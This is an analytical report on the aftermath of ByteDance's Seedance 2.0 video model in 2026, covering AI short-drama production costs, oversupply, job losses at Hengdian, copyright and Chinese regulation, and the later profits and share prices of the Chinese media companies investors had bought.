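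The sale gives investors only a weak signal about iReader's prospects. ByteDance knew more than anyone about the model and about how Douyin would treat outside producers, and it reduced its stake in a company that many people were buying as a beneficiary. But the stake was small for a group of its size, and companies sell shares for many reasons. iReader's controlling shareholders, directors and executives did not trade during the rally, according to its notice of 13 February. Jiecheng reported that its controlling shareholder did not trade on 9 or 10 February.

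The sale of 7 million Huanrui shares on 10 and 11 February was ordered by a court and had even less to do with anyone's view of AI. The shareholder, the investment firm Qingyou Qianhe, had pledged the shares to a bank in 2017 and later defaulted. A court in Tianjin froze them in 2022, according to Huanrui's *关于公司持股 5%以上股东所持部分股份被司法强制执行暨解除质押及冻结的进展公告* (2026). The sale would probably have gone ahead in a quiet week too, although a rising price made buyers easier to find.

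The three COL directors and executives who announced plans to sell shares on 3 February had to wait 15 trading days, so they could not sell until March, after the rally. They sold 649,682 shares, or 0.09% of the company, according to COL's *Announcement on the Completion of Share Reduction Plan* (2026). At the closing price on 13 February, those shares would have been worth about 24 million yuan.

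COL's plan to issue new shares mattered more to its investors. By April it had applied for a second listing, in Hong Kong, and it needed the money. During 2025, losses had reduced its net assets from 985 million to 296 million yuan, and its short-term borrowing had risen from 228 million to 386 million. New shareholders would be entitled to part of any future profit, so COL would have to earn more for existing shareholders to get the same amount. A higher share price would reduce this dilution, because COL could raise the same sum by issuing fewer shares.

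## What happened to drama production after February

AI video made drama cheaper to produce, and Chinese companies released far more of it. They put out about 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, 95% of them AI productions. Few of these found a large audience, and by the summer platforms were paying much less per view.

### What an AI drama costs

The saving from AI depends heavily on which productions are compared. In *AI重塑短剧制作模式*, published in the China Securities Journal in April 2026, Liu reported that live-action drama cost 50,000 to 100,000 yuan per episode and took two to four weeks to produce, while AI drama cost less than 5,000 yuan per episode and took three to seven days. Liu took these figures from a trade site's quarterly report and did not say how many dramas it covered or which costs it counted.

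The live-action figure looks too high for an ordinary short drama, since at that rate a 60-episode serial would cost at least 3 million yuan. Yuanzhuo's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞* (2026) describes a 60-episode costume drama filmed in five days for about 200,000 yuan. That is roughly 3,300 yuan per episode, within Liu's range for AI.

Other estimates compare the cost of whole dramas. Le, Lü and Chen (2026), in *商业秘密｜AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相*, quoted the film producer Chen Qi as saying that AI cut the cost by two-thirds. TMTPost put the saving at three-quarters. Yule Zibenlun's *短剧演员大撤退* (2026) put the cost of AI drama at one-fiftieth that of live action, a saving of 98%.

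Much of the disagreement comes from the cost of live-action drama. In *郑州与横店之间* (2026), the Chinese outlet Xiutai reported that competition for actors had pushed the cost of a live-action drama from 200,000 yuan to between 1.2 and 1.5 million. One producer said an AI drama cost about 60,000 yuan, half for computing and half for labour. That is 95% less than a 1.2 million yuan drama, but only 67% less than the 180,000 yuan another company charged for low-budget live action in 2026. These comparisons exclude advertising. Producers also have to pay rent and wages between orders.

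*Journey to the West: Mistaking the Jade Emperor for My Father*, an AI comic drama, was released on Lunar New Year's Eve. Fang reported that ten people made it in 20 days with 100,000 yuan of computing, and that it passed 100 million plays in 35 hours. The 100,000 yuan excludes wages for 200 person-days of work, which would double the cost at an assumed 500 yuan a day. The team used its own tool, FreeToon, and must have started by late January to finish in time. The drama shows that small teams could already make a hit before ByteDance released Seedance 2.0.

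Later computing bills suggest that producers were still throwing away most of the video they generated. One company told Xiutai that it paid ByteDance's cloud business nearly 2 million yuan between May and August, at about 1 yuan per generated second. Its early dramas each needed 25,000 to 30,000 yuan of computing, enough for 25,000 to 30,000 seconds. If each drama ran 100 minutes, or 6,000 seconds, the company used 20% to 24% of the video it generated, no better than the rate analysts had reported for older models. At the 90% usable rate that circulated in February, each drama would have needed about 6,700 yuan of computing.

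The company's bills later fell, and they depended heavily on the user's skill. Former film editors knew which shot was missing and generated only that one, while beginners often redid whole scenes. Higher standards raise costs. The makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI film, generated more than 16,000 clips for its first 22 minutes and kept 253 shots, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026).

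Some of the improvement came from practice rather than from a new model. Chengfeng Polang, a producer in Zhengzhou, set up an AI team of two or three people in December 2025. The team's first drama took about a month, cost nearly 50,000 yuan in computing, and lost money. Its third took 20 days and brought in four times its cost. By early April, about 90% of the company's staff were working on AI drama.

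Costs stopped falling for some companies. Chen Qi said the cost of AI drama had risen from 1,000 yuan per minute to 3,000 or even 5,000 within half a year. A small subcontractor in Zhengzhou, however, told TMTPost that it was paid about 500 yuan per minute for work of a quality that used to bring in 1,000. These companies probably worked at opposite ends of the market, but both had to produce better pictures to win work.

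### Output and viewing

DataEye counted 221,900 new AI dramas and comic dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2026. It had counted more than 60,000 comic dramas there in all of 2025, so the yearly pace rose about sevenfold. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the newer count also includes lifelike AI dramas, whose characters look like real people.

Live-action drama shrank much less than its falling share of output suggests. By the industry association's figures, companies made about 6,000 dramas without AI in the first quarter, or 2,000 a month. This is consistent with Le and colleagues, who found that monthly live-action releases fell 16%, from 1,934 at the start of the year to 1,629 in June. AI dramas reached 95% of releases mainly because companies made so many more of them.

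AI's share of viewing was smaller than its share of releases, and it was growing before Seedance 2.0. Lifelike AI dramas held 38% of the places on DataEye's top-100 list of comic dramas for January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Liu. The list ranks comic dramas, so it does not measure AI's share of all short-drama viewing. During the Spring Festival period up to 18 February, short dramas drew 8.67 billion plays across all platforms, and lifelike AI dramas received nearly 30% of them. Seedance 2.0 had been available for less than two weeks by then, so producers had probably made most of these dramas with older tools.

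The most popular dramas shifted away from live action later. All of the top ten on Hongguo were live-action on 19 March, but only four were by 20 July. Fantasy and disaster stories, which are expensive to film, had moved almost entirely to AI.

Viewers also spent more than DataEye had expected. The firm had forecast a comic-drama market of 24 billion yuan for 2026. It later estimated that AI dramas had brought in 22 billion yuan between January and May and could reach 40 billion for the year. The later estimate covers a wider category, which accounts for some of the difference. The 40 billion yuan forecast also implies that monthly revenue will fall from an average of 4.4 billion yuan to about 2.6 billion for the rest of the year.

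### Lost work at Hengdian

Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang province built around film sets, had become a centre of short-drama production. Wang Zhongyun's July article in Xinmin Weekly, *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026), reported that actors and crews returned after the Spring Festival to find that jobs they had agreed to had gone to AI productions. There were fewer crews than a year earlier, and even fewer than three years earlier. Wang nevertheless concluded that AI was still some way from replacing live actors completely.

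Estimates of the decline range from a quarter to three-quarters, and some do not fit the published counts. Hengdian received 4,016 short-drama crews in 2025 and 1,499 in the first five months of 2026. Yuanzhuo called this a fall of at least 50%, but 1,499 is only about 10% fewer than Hengdian would receive in five months at its average 2025 rate. The number could have halved only if three-quarters of the 2025 crews had arrived in the first five months of that year. A 50% fall is more plausible for the months after the holiday, because January and early February were still busy.

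Yule Zibenlun reported that the average number of crews filming each week fell by nearly a quarter in the first half of the year, while the number of new live-action shoots fell by 75%. The two figures measure different things, but they differ so much that either could mislead if quoted alone.

The effect on workers is clearer. CNR's *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026) reported that the day rate for featured extras had fallen from as much as 600 yuan to 300. Leading short-drama actors who had earned 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a day were getting about 10,000, a fall of at least 80%, though Yule Zibenlun put it at nearly 50%. One large company had ended its contracts with more than 100 of its roughly 200 signed actors. Deyu, which made over 400 live-action dramas in 2025, cut its staff from more than 200 to about 30.

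Xu Peng, a graduate of China's Central Academy of Drama, had agreed to star in two dramas after the holiday, but the company cancelled both to concentrate on AI. Xu went home to sell vegetables and later turned down offers to do a week's filming in three or four days at a lower daily rate, according to Dahe Daily's *受AI短剧冲击，横店演员失业卖凉皮* (2026).

Few camera and lighting crews could simply switch to AI work. A studio in Zhengzhou moved 20 to 30 camera staff into an office to try it, but they soon went back to filming. They had to wait 5 to 10 minutes for each clip and start again if their instructions left out a detail. Editors adapted more easily. Chengfeng Polang hired many recent vocational-college graduates for its AI team.

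Cuts in platform payments, as well as AI, contributed to the fall in live-action work. Between December 2025 and March 2026, platforms withdrew some of the minimum payments that had protected producers from failure. A manager at Chengfeng Polang told Xiutai that Hongguo's statements from around 15 February showed producers earning roughly half as much as before. A drama that reached 50 million on the app's popularity index had previously earned 1 to 1.5 million yuan and now earned 400,000 to 600,000. Chengfeng Polang's partners immediately told it to stop any project without a signed contract.

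These cuts would have reduced filming even without a better video model, especially after a year in which actors' fees had soared. But cheap AI dramas also gave platforms less reason to pay for live action, so the two causes are hard to separate. An actor interviewed by CNR said work had begun to recover by June. Several companies had tried AI and found that it wasn't as cheap as it seemed, because they had to generate each shot many times. They cut live-action shoots to two or three a month, but still filmed 90% of the content of new dramas with real actors and used AI as a supporting tool.

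### Too many dramas and falling payments

DataEye treats 50 million plays as the break-even point for a drama. Only 2,886 (1.3%) of the AI dramas that appeared on Douyin in the first half of 2026 reached it, and 1,055 (0.48%) passed 100 million.

Reports that the hit rate was falling are less certain. Newrank's *AI短剧的下一个风口，是孵化原生AI演员？* (2026) cites an industry report in which the share of AI dramas with over 100 million plays fell from 0.18% in December to 0.117% in February. DataEye's figure for the first half of the year is about four times the February one. That does not prove a recovery, since a drama released in January had months to collect plays before the half-year count, and the two reports may count different dramas.

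Average revenue gives stronger evidence of oversupply. DataEye's figures for 2025 imply about 280,000 yuan of market revenue for each comic drama on Douyin. If releases were spread evenly over the first half of 2026, the equivalent figure for January to May is about 119,000 yuan, a fall of 58%. The comparison is rough because the revenue covers all platforms and the newer figures include more kinds of drama. The average also doesn't show how much of the revenue went to a few hits.

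Platforms also cut the rates they pay. A producer told Le and colleagues that an ordinary AI drama used to earn 800 to 1,000 yuan per 10,000 plays and might now earn 100. At 100 yuan, a drama that cost 60,000 yuan to produce needs 6 million plays to recover that cost, not counting advertising, up from 750,000 plays at 800 yuan. Fewer than 6% of the new AI dramas reached 10 million plays.

Companies that made dramas to order avoided some of this risk, but their customers knew roughly what production cost, because computing prices are public and wages are easy to estimate. So a platform could offer 55,000 yuan for a drama that cost 60,000 to make.

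Many producers tried selling abroad, where AI dramas were still scarce in April and May. By July so many Chinese teams had done the same that some dramas earned $1 or less per 10,000 plays, according to TMTPost. One team made five dramas for foreign viewers, several of which drew 20 to 30 million plays within two weeks. Together they earned little more than 100,000 yuan.

The evidence was better for the analysts who had expected good stories to become more valuable. Of the 30 most popular AI dramas on Hongguo in the first half of the year, 19 were adaptations of existing IP. This favours owners of well-known titles, but it does not show that the thousands of obscure novels in their libraries had gained value.

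### Seedance 2.5, prices and rivals

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 at the end of July. Its clips can last 30 seconds instead of 15, so a two-minute episode needs at least four clips instead of eight and has fewer joins to repair. A producer can supply up to 50 reference files, including 30 images. The model can also change one object in a clip without regenerating the whole clip, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026). This should reduce waste, because a small fault no longer ruins an otherwise good shot.

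Some teams went back to version 2.0. A worker at a company in Hangzhou told TMTPost that version 2.5 followed instructions more literally, so it produced worse results when staff could not describe the camera and lighting precisely. The company penalised employees for wasted clips, which discouraged them from learning the new version. The Zhengzhou subcontractor used 2.5 for the impressive shots in its samples and cheaper models for the rest.

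Better pictures did not guarantee a better drama either. Three people made most of the early episodes of *The Girl Who Was Laid Off* with a fairly basic tool, and the first season drew over 300 million plays on Douyin. The team used Seedance 2.5 for the second season, and viewers complained about the plot and the artificial-looking acting. The team was also working faster to keep up with demand, so the model may not have caused these problems.

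Reports of a Seedance price cut in September mostly concern negotiated discounts. Volcano Engine's published rates range from a few tenths of a yuan to 1 yuan per second, depending on the video model, according to Xiutai. Resellers told TMTPost that customers could get version 2.0 for as little as 55% of the usual price, and version 2.5 for 88%. One quoted about 0.44 yuan per second for version 2.0. Version 2.5 cost 0.60 yuan per second at 480p and 1.36 yuan at 720p.

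At 0.44 yuan per second, the 25,000 to 30,000 seconds that a drama needed in the earlier example would cost 11,000 to 13,200 yuan, at least 14,000 yuan less than at 1 yuan per second. That saving matters to a producer with a 60,000 yuan budget, but it cannot make up for a fall of nearly 90% in revenue per view.

The discounts followed the release of H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Producers can run H3 on their own computers, and it costs about 0.1 yuan per second. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of customers, mostly in advertising and other work that does not need convincing human movement. H3 still had limits for drama. One company spent 150,000 yuan to install it, sometimes waited nearly two hours for a finished clip, and decided to keep buying Seedance.

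Seedance also had close competition on quality. In spring 2026 it scored 1,460 points for text-to-video in Arena's blind votes, and Alibaba's HappyHorse scored 1,444. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 16-point lead means voters would prefer Seedance about 52% of the time. HappyHorse led three of four categories in a second ranking, by Artificial Analysis, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* (2026). Kuaishou's Kling trailed both models on both rankings. These votes are on short clips, but drama makers also need characters to look the same across dozens of shots.

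In a report in early August, a broker described AI comic dramas as oversupplied, with a falling hit rate. The broker still expected Seedance 2.5 to benefit COL, China Literature, Enlight, Huace and Huanrui, according to CFi's *Seedance 2.5发布驱动AI视频内容时代* (2026). All five had been linked to Seedance in February.

### Copyright claims and Chinese rules

Hollywood studios objected to Seedance 2.0 within days of its launch. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters after users shared clips of characters such as Spider-Man and SpongeBob. By 16 February, ByteDance had promised safeguards against copies of famous characters and fake videos of celebrities, as Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported. Six studios also demanded that ByteDance stop training models on their copyrighted material.

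When ByteDance later added the model to its video editor CapCut, it blocked uploaded images of real faces and copyrighted characters and put an invisible watermark in the generated videos. It was less clear whether the same safeguards applied to Seedance on other companies' services.

In August ByteDance signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, which had sent its own cease-and-desist letter in February. The agreement covers Seedance and ByteDance's image model Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that ByteDance had added safeguards.

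Jackson Chen's Engadget article, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026), reported that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what both sides intend to do. It does not by itself license films for training or settle claims over past use, so the studios' demand about training may still be unresolved. The dispute probably had little effect on Chinese drama makers, who mostly adapt Chinese stories.

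Chinese regulation affected them more directly. From 1 April, producers had to register AI comic dramas before releasing them. From 1 July, the broadcasting regulator sorted AI dramas by budget and subject, according to Xinhua's *广电总局发布AI微短剧分类分层标准* (2026). The top category covered dramas that cost 800,000 yuan or more, or dealt mainly with subjects such as politics, religion or the police. The middle category covered those costing between 300,000 and 800,000 yuan. An ordinary AI drama costing 50,000 to 100,000 yuan therefore belonged in the lowest. In June, the regulator also proposed that AI dramas carry a visible label, according to IT Home's *国家广播电视总局* (2026).

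In October the central government urged caution in using AI in labour-intensive industries, to limit the harm to workers. Juchao Wave's *基层演员，AI刀下第一鬼* (2026) noted that China's first entirely AI-made feature film with a cinema licence opened the day the policy became public.

On 5 November a broadcasting official repeated the regulator's policy of supporting live-action drama and regulating AI drama. Platforms must have people review every drama before release, and the regulator will act against pirated remakes, AI-rewritten stories and unauthorised use of faces or voices, according to Xinhua's *广电总局重申* (2026).

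Human review alone would probably not stop AI dramas from being released in such large numbers. If the 221,900 released on Douyin in the first half of the year each lasted 100 minutes, about 370 full-time reviewers could have watched all of them once. The official also promised to support live-action dramas through funding, awards and platforms' recommendation algorithms. That could hurt AI producers more than human review would, since most of their dramas already reached few viewers.

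## What happened to the companies' profits and share prices

AI drama brought in more revenue for some of the companies whose shares investors bought in February, but it had not clearly raised profit at COL, iReader, China Literature, Huace or Huanrui by autumn 2026. COL and iReader were still losing money. China Literature's profit fell by 84%, and Huace's rose mainly because of a business that supplies computing power.

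The table shows each company's latest results and its share price gain in the launch week. The results for COL and iReader cover January to September, and the others cover January to June.

| Company | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Profit or loss | Profit or loss a year earlier | Share price, 6 to 13 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iReader | 2,775 million yuan | +12.7% | Loss of 68 million yuan | A larger loss | +61.1% |
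| COL | 833 million yuan | −17.6% | Loss of 132 million yuan | Loss of 520 million yuan | +23.5% |
| China Literature | 3,531 million yuan | +10.7% | Profit of 135 million yuan | Profit of about 850 million yuan | +14.8% |
| Huace | 685 million yuan | −13.2% | Profit of 167 million yuan | Profit of 118 million yuan | +5.8% |
| Huanrui | 248 million yuan | +25.2% | Loss of 144 million yuan | Loss of 6 million yuan | – |

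### Companies that earned more from drama

China Literature offers the clearest evidence of growth. Its short dramas and AI-animated dramas together brought in more than 430 million yuan in the first half of 2026, a 2.3-fold increase, according to The Standard's *Tencent's China Literature profit sinks 84.1pc for the first half of 2026* (2026). If that means 2.3 times the earlier figure, dramas added about 240 million yuan. China Literature (2026) announced in August that revenue in the division that develops its IP rose 40.3% to 1.69 billion yuan, so dramas would account for about half of the division's growth. The drama figure includes live-action productions, so AI's contribution could be much smaller.

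Revenue from the company's older business, online reading, fell 7.3% to 1.84 billion yuan over the same period. This drop of about 145 million yuan offset more than half of the revenue that the dramas added. Cheng Shui Tong (2026), writing for the Hong Kong business site Bamboo Works, attributed the fall in profit to tax-related expenses. Adjusted profit, which excludes items that the company considers unusual, also fell by 49%, to 259 million yuan.

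Kunlun Tech, which runs the overseas drama app DramaWave, did better. It was one of the seven companies that Fang had named before trading began on 9 February. Its revenue rose 43.6% to 5.36 billion yuan in the first half, and it made a profit of 1.09 billion yuan, after a loss a year earlier. Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists AI short-drama platforms and the web browser Opera as the main sources of growth. The summary does not split the profit between them, so drama may have contributed little. Kunlun has an advantage over producers that depend on Douyin, because it owns an app where people watch dramas.

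### Smaller losses at COL and iReader

COL's loss shrank by 388 million yuan in the first nine months, an annual rate of about 518 million. That is close to the extra 500 million yuan a year that would have justified its share price rise in February, assuming the extra profit never grew. But the share price before the launch probably already reflected some recovery at its overseas app, FlareFlow, so the smaller loss is good news only to the extent that the improvement came sooner or was larger than investors had expected.

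COL's revenue also fell in the third quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in AI drama. According to DoNews' *中文在线2026年三季度营收降43.95%，终止H股上市* (2026), it was 255 million yuan, 44% less than a year before. Revenue for the first half had risen by about 4%, so the whole decline came after June. The quarterly loss of 89 million yuan was about twice the loss for the first half.

Part of that decline has little to do with Seedance. *The Legend of Hei 2*, an animated film based on COL's own characters, opened in China in July 2025. It took more than 533 million yuan at Chinese cinemas, and merchandise sales rose with it, according to COL's annual report. The decline is therefore measured against an unusually good third quarter of 2025. COL may also have spent less on promoting FlareFlow, which would reduce both its revenue and its losses.

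Several of COL's AI dramas passed 100 million plays, and FlareFlow began showing lifelike AI dramas in several languages, according to Sina Finance's *中文在线前三季减亏74.63% AI+出海双轮驱动迎经营拐点* (2026). The article measures these dramas by plays and popularity, but platforms had cut what they paid per play. AI was also not COL's only source of hits, since one of its live-action dramas reached 360 million plays over the same period.

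COL's cash flow was more encouraging. Its operations used 173 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Caiwen's *中文在线前三季净利减亏74.63%，AI互动剧及出海拓展成长路径* (2026) reports a 124.78% improvement, which implies that operations brought in about 43 million yuan in the same months of 2026. COL needed that cash because its board abandoned the planned Hong Kong listing on 7 October. The board said that normal business would continue. COL started the year with net assets of 296 million yuan, and a loss of 132 million would reduce them to about 164 million if nothing else changed.

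iReader's revenue grew, but more slowly as the year went on. JRJ's *掌阅科技前三季度营收27.75亿元同比增12.73%，归母净亏损同比收窄* (2026) reports growth of 12.7% for the nine months and 6% for the third quarter, which implies about 17% for the first half. The slowdown came as AI dramas were flooding the market. iReader described AI short dramas as a source of growth, and an adaptation of one of its novels passed 200 million plays on Douyin.

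At the nine-month pace, iReader would lose about 91 million yuan in 2026, roughly 104 million less than the loss it had forecast for 2025. Even if AI drama accounted for all of that improvement, 104 million yuan would be only a sixth of the extra 630 million a year needed to justify iReader's February rise, assuming no further growth. Growth could still speed up later, but the slower third quarter made that less likely.

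### Huace's computing business

Huace was the only company in the table to report a higher profit, but its growth came in a different business from the one most buyers had bet on. According to Huace's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), revenue from producing and distributing television series fell 90%, to 35 million yuan. The company attributed the fall to timing, because a studio can record most of the revenue from a series only when it delivers the series. Revenue from its computing business, which trades equipment and sells cloud services, grew 184%, to 160 million yuan.

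Huace's total gross profit rose by 33 million yuan, but computing added about 53 million, so gross profit would have fallen without it. Some brokers had expected AI video to increase demand for computing, but they had recommended Huace as a drama producer. An investor who bought the shares expecting cheaper production could therefore have been right that Huace would do well, but for the wrong reason.

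About half of Huace's 167 million yuan profit came from subsidies, investment gains and other items outside normal operations. Without them, profit rose by 12 million yuan, to 84 million. The computing business also brought new risks. Huace's long-term borrowing grew from 347 million to 1.24 billion yuan in six months, and its advance payments to suppliers, mainly for computing equipment, rose from 446 million to 2.27 billion.

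Huace was still spending more on AI drama than it was earning from it. By August, it had two AI projects in full production, one based on *Journey to the West* and the other on a classic Chinese history. The company had also used AI tools in several conventional series and said the tools were beginning to cut costs and bring in revenue. But its revenue table does not list AI drama, and its research spending fell 42%, to less than 10 million yuan.

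The same report describes more than 50,000 hours of programmes and 1.5 million minutes of original footage as data assets for the AI age. Some investors had made a similar bet on training data when they bought shares in Visual China. Huace had begun selling AI video ringtones and alarm clocks voiced by stars, but it reported no separate revenue from supplying footage to AI developers. Huace, whose shares investors had bought because of Seedance, had also bought a stake in Seedance's rival Kling.

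### Huanrui's unexplained loss

Huanrui's revenue rose by 50 million yuan while its loss grew by 137 million. The summary of its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), gives no reason for the loss and does not mention AI drama. Blaming AI, whether through spending on the new tools or competition from cheaper dramas, would therefore be a guess.

Huanrui's cash flow makes heavy spending on AI a less likely cause of its loss. Its operations used 24 million yuan of cash, down from 131 million a year earlier, even though the loss was far larger. When a company's loss grows while its cash use falls, it has usually recorded costs that it paid earlier, or written down unsold series or customers' unpaid bills. Huanrui's total assets also fell by a quarter in six months, which would fit either explanation.

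A disclosed price cut probably did hurt Huanrui's results. In 2021 the company agreed to supply two series to iQiyi for 600 million yuan. The parties later lowered the price to 540 million, and in April 2026 they lowered it again to 500 million. The latest cut could explain at most 40 million yuan of Huanrui's larger loss. Studios' results depend on their customers' finances as well as on the cost of making video.

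### iQiyi's shrinking audience

iQiyi seemed to be one of the companies with the most to lose from cheap video. It took in 12.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and lost 582 million, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, an opinion column from November whose title translates as "Seedance is killing the iQiyis". Revenue was about 8% below its average for a half-year in 2025.

But iQiyi's revenue had already fallen 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks much like a continuation of that decline. Hongguo had been attracting viewers with free live-action dramas since 2023. Its users already spent an average of 125 minutes a day on it in February 2026, before producers could have released many dramas made with Seedance 2.0.

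The column cites research by the Japanese bank Nomura, which found that time spent on iQiyi in July was 27% lower than a year earlier, while time spent on Hongguo was up 157%. Hongguo had 168 million daily users, more than iQiyi, Tencent Video, Youku and Mango TV combined. Tencent Video and Youku lost even more viewing time than iQiyi.

AI probably contributed by giving Hongguo far more to show, but free viewing and short episodes were already drawing people away, and these figures cannot separate the effects. They do show that ByteDance could gain from AI drama as a platform even when individual producers earned very little.

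### Kuaishou and the plan to list Kling

Kuaishou's share price barely moved when Seedance 2.0 appeared, and Kling's revenue suggests that investors were right not to panic. According to TMTPost's *可灵成不了Seedance*, published in July, Kling's revenue rose from 340 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025 to more than 650 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly doubling even though its strongest competitor arrived that quarter.

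Seedance had little time to affect those sales, and Kling had a separate success that winter. In December, Kling introduced a feature that makes the person in a photograph copy the movements in a video. Clips of dancing pets became popular abroad, and daily revenue from Kling's mobile app doubled between December and January. About 70% of Kling's 2025 revenue came from outside China, where Seedance was hard to get at first.

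Professional customers were more likely to switch. Liu Jiaming, founder of the overseas video service CrePal, told TMTPost that Seedance 2.0 was by far the most used model on the service and that customers asked for it by name. Xinwan'er, a trade publication, estimated that Seedance was earning about 40 million yuan a day and Kling 7 million. If Kling's figure covers all its sales, Kling was earning about 640 million yuan a quarter, which would mean its sales had stopped growing but had not fallen.

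Reports that Kuaishou would list Kling as a separate company appeared in May. At one point, Kling's reported valuation was more than two-thirds of Kuaishou's total market value. If that was the $20 billion valuation reported early in Kling's fundraising, Kuaishou was worth less than $30 billion. Kuaishou's investors probably did not believe Kling was worth $20 billion, since that would have left less than $10 billion for the rest of the group, including its main video app.

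The reported valuation later fell to $18 billion and then $15 billion. Competition from Seedance may be the reason, although buyers in a private sale also bargain over price. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all invested. Each has a video site that competes with ByteDance for viewers, so they had a reason to support a rival model even if they expected only a modest return. In October, Kuaishou released Kling 4.0, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, the same limit as Seedance 2.5.

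### How much Seedance earned

ByteDance has not published Seedance's revenue. The most often repeated figure was more than 1 billion yuan a month, which 36Kr attributed to people close to Volcano Engine. Xinwan'er's estimate of 40 million yuan a day comes to about 1.2 billion a month.

According to TMTPost, Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, said at a press session in June that every revenue figure in circulation was too high, and joked that his finance department kept asking whether he was hiding money. He did not give a correct figure. He had a reason to play the revenue down, because customers ask for discounts when they think a supplier is making a lot of money, but he was also one of the few people speaking publicly who knew the real number.

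The number of AI dramas gives a rough check on the rumour. Companies released about 37,000 a month on Douyin in the first half of the year. If each had needed 25,000 to 30,000 yuan of computing, as one producer's early dramas did, the total would have been 920 million to 1.1 billion yuan a month. Dramas alone could therefore have produced the rumoured revenue only if nearly all producers had used Seedance and spent that much. Many made simple animations or used cheaper models, so Tan's denial is plausible unless other industries were buying a lot of video.

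It is less clear whether Seedance made a profit. The same TMTPost article quotes someone, without making clear who, as saying that each second of video costs several yuan to generate and that more users mean bigger losses. That conflicts with the reported gross margin of 70% and is hard to reconcile with September's discounted price of about 0.44 yuan a second for version 2.0. A company may sell at a loss to win customers, but costs of several yuan a second would have made those discounts extremely expensive.

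Even half of the rumoured revenue would be 500 million yuan a month, more than five times COL's average monthly revenue in 2026.

### The response to Seedance 2.5

ByteDance released a better model, Seedance 2.5, at the end of July, which gave the market a second chance to react. In the report that CFi summarised on Monday 3 August, the broker described media shares as strong and credited progress in AI applications. The report gave no returns for the sector or any company, so it is much weaker evidence than February's closing prices.

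Other news would make any rise hard to interpret. The same summary covers a preview of DeepSeek's V4 language model, an update to Tencent's AI assistant WorkBuddy, and regulators' approval of 197 games in July, which would help many media companies.

The broker expected the owners of well-known stories to gain, along with Kuaishou and Alibaba, even though those two companies sell competing models. That could be right if better video attracts customers to the whole industry. However, a forecast that ByteDance's customers and competitors will all gain is hard to disprove.

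Huace, Linmon and Perfect World tried the new version early, according to a promotional article on the financial site CNFOL. Huace made a short concept video, while Linmon tested ways of combining filmed actors with generated backgrounds. The article does not mention any revenue from these customer trials.

A smaller response in August would not prove that investors regretted buying in February. Version 2.5 was probably less of a surprise because it improved a model that producers already used. Investors had also had almost six months to see how quickly competition could reduce producers' earnings.

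### What later share prices can show

Share prices in December 2026 can show whether a February buyer made money, but they reveal little about how much Seedance was worth to a company in February. About 190 trading days had passed since the launch week. Suppose that unrelated news typically moves a share by 3% a day, and that each day's move is independent of the last. The typical size of the combined movement grows with the square root of the number of days:

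3% × √190 ≈ 41%

COL's shares beat other media shares by 20 percentage points in the launch week. Unrelated news would typically move the share price about twice that much by December, so COL could have lost the whole gain, or doubled it, without investors changing their minds about AI video. Subtracting the return of the CSI 300 or the media sector would remove some of this noise, but not the effects of a hit film or a cancelled share listing.

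Even a buyer who paid a fair price for a one-in-five chance of large profits at COL would be disappointed four times out of five. Later losses at one company therefore cannot show whether the original price was too high. Results across many companies and several launches would be more informative, especially with drama profits separated from the rest.

China Literature's shares rose 10% after the August results, but Cheng Shui Tong put them at only a fifth of their peak. The shares had passed HK$100 soon after the company listed in 2017, so a fifth of the peak would be a little over HK$20. They closed at HK$34.42 on the last trading day before Seedance 2.0 appeared. An investor who bought then, correctly expecting drama revenue to more than double, would have lost roughly a third of their money by August.
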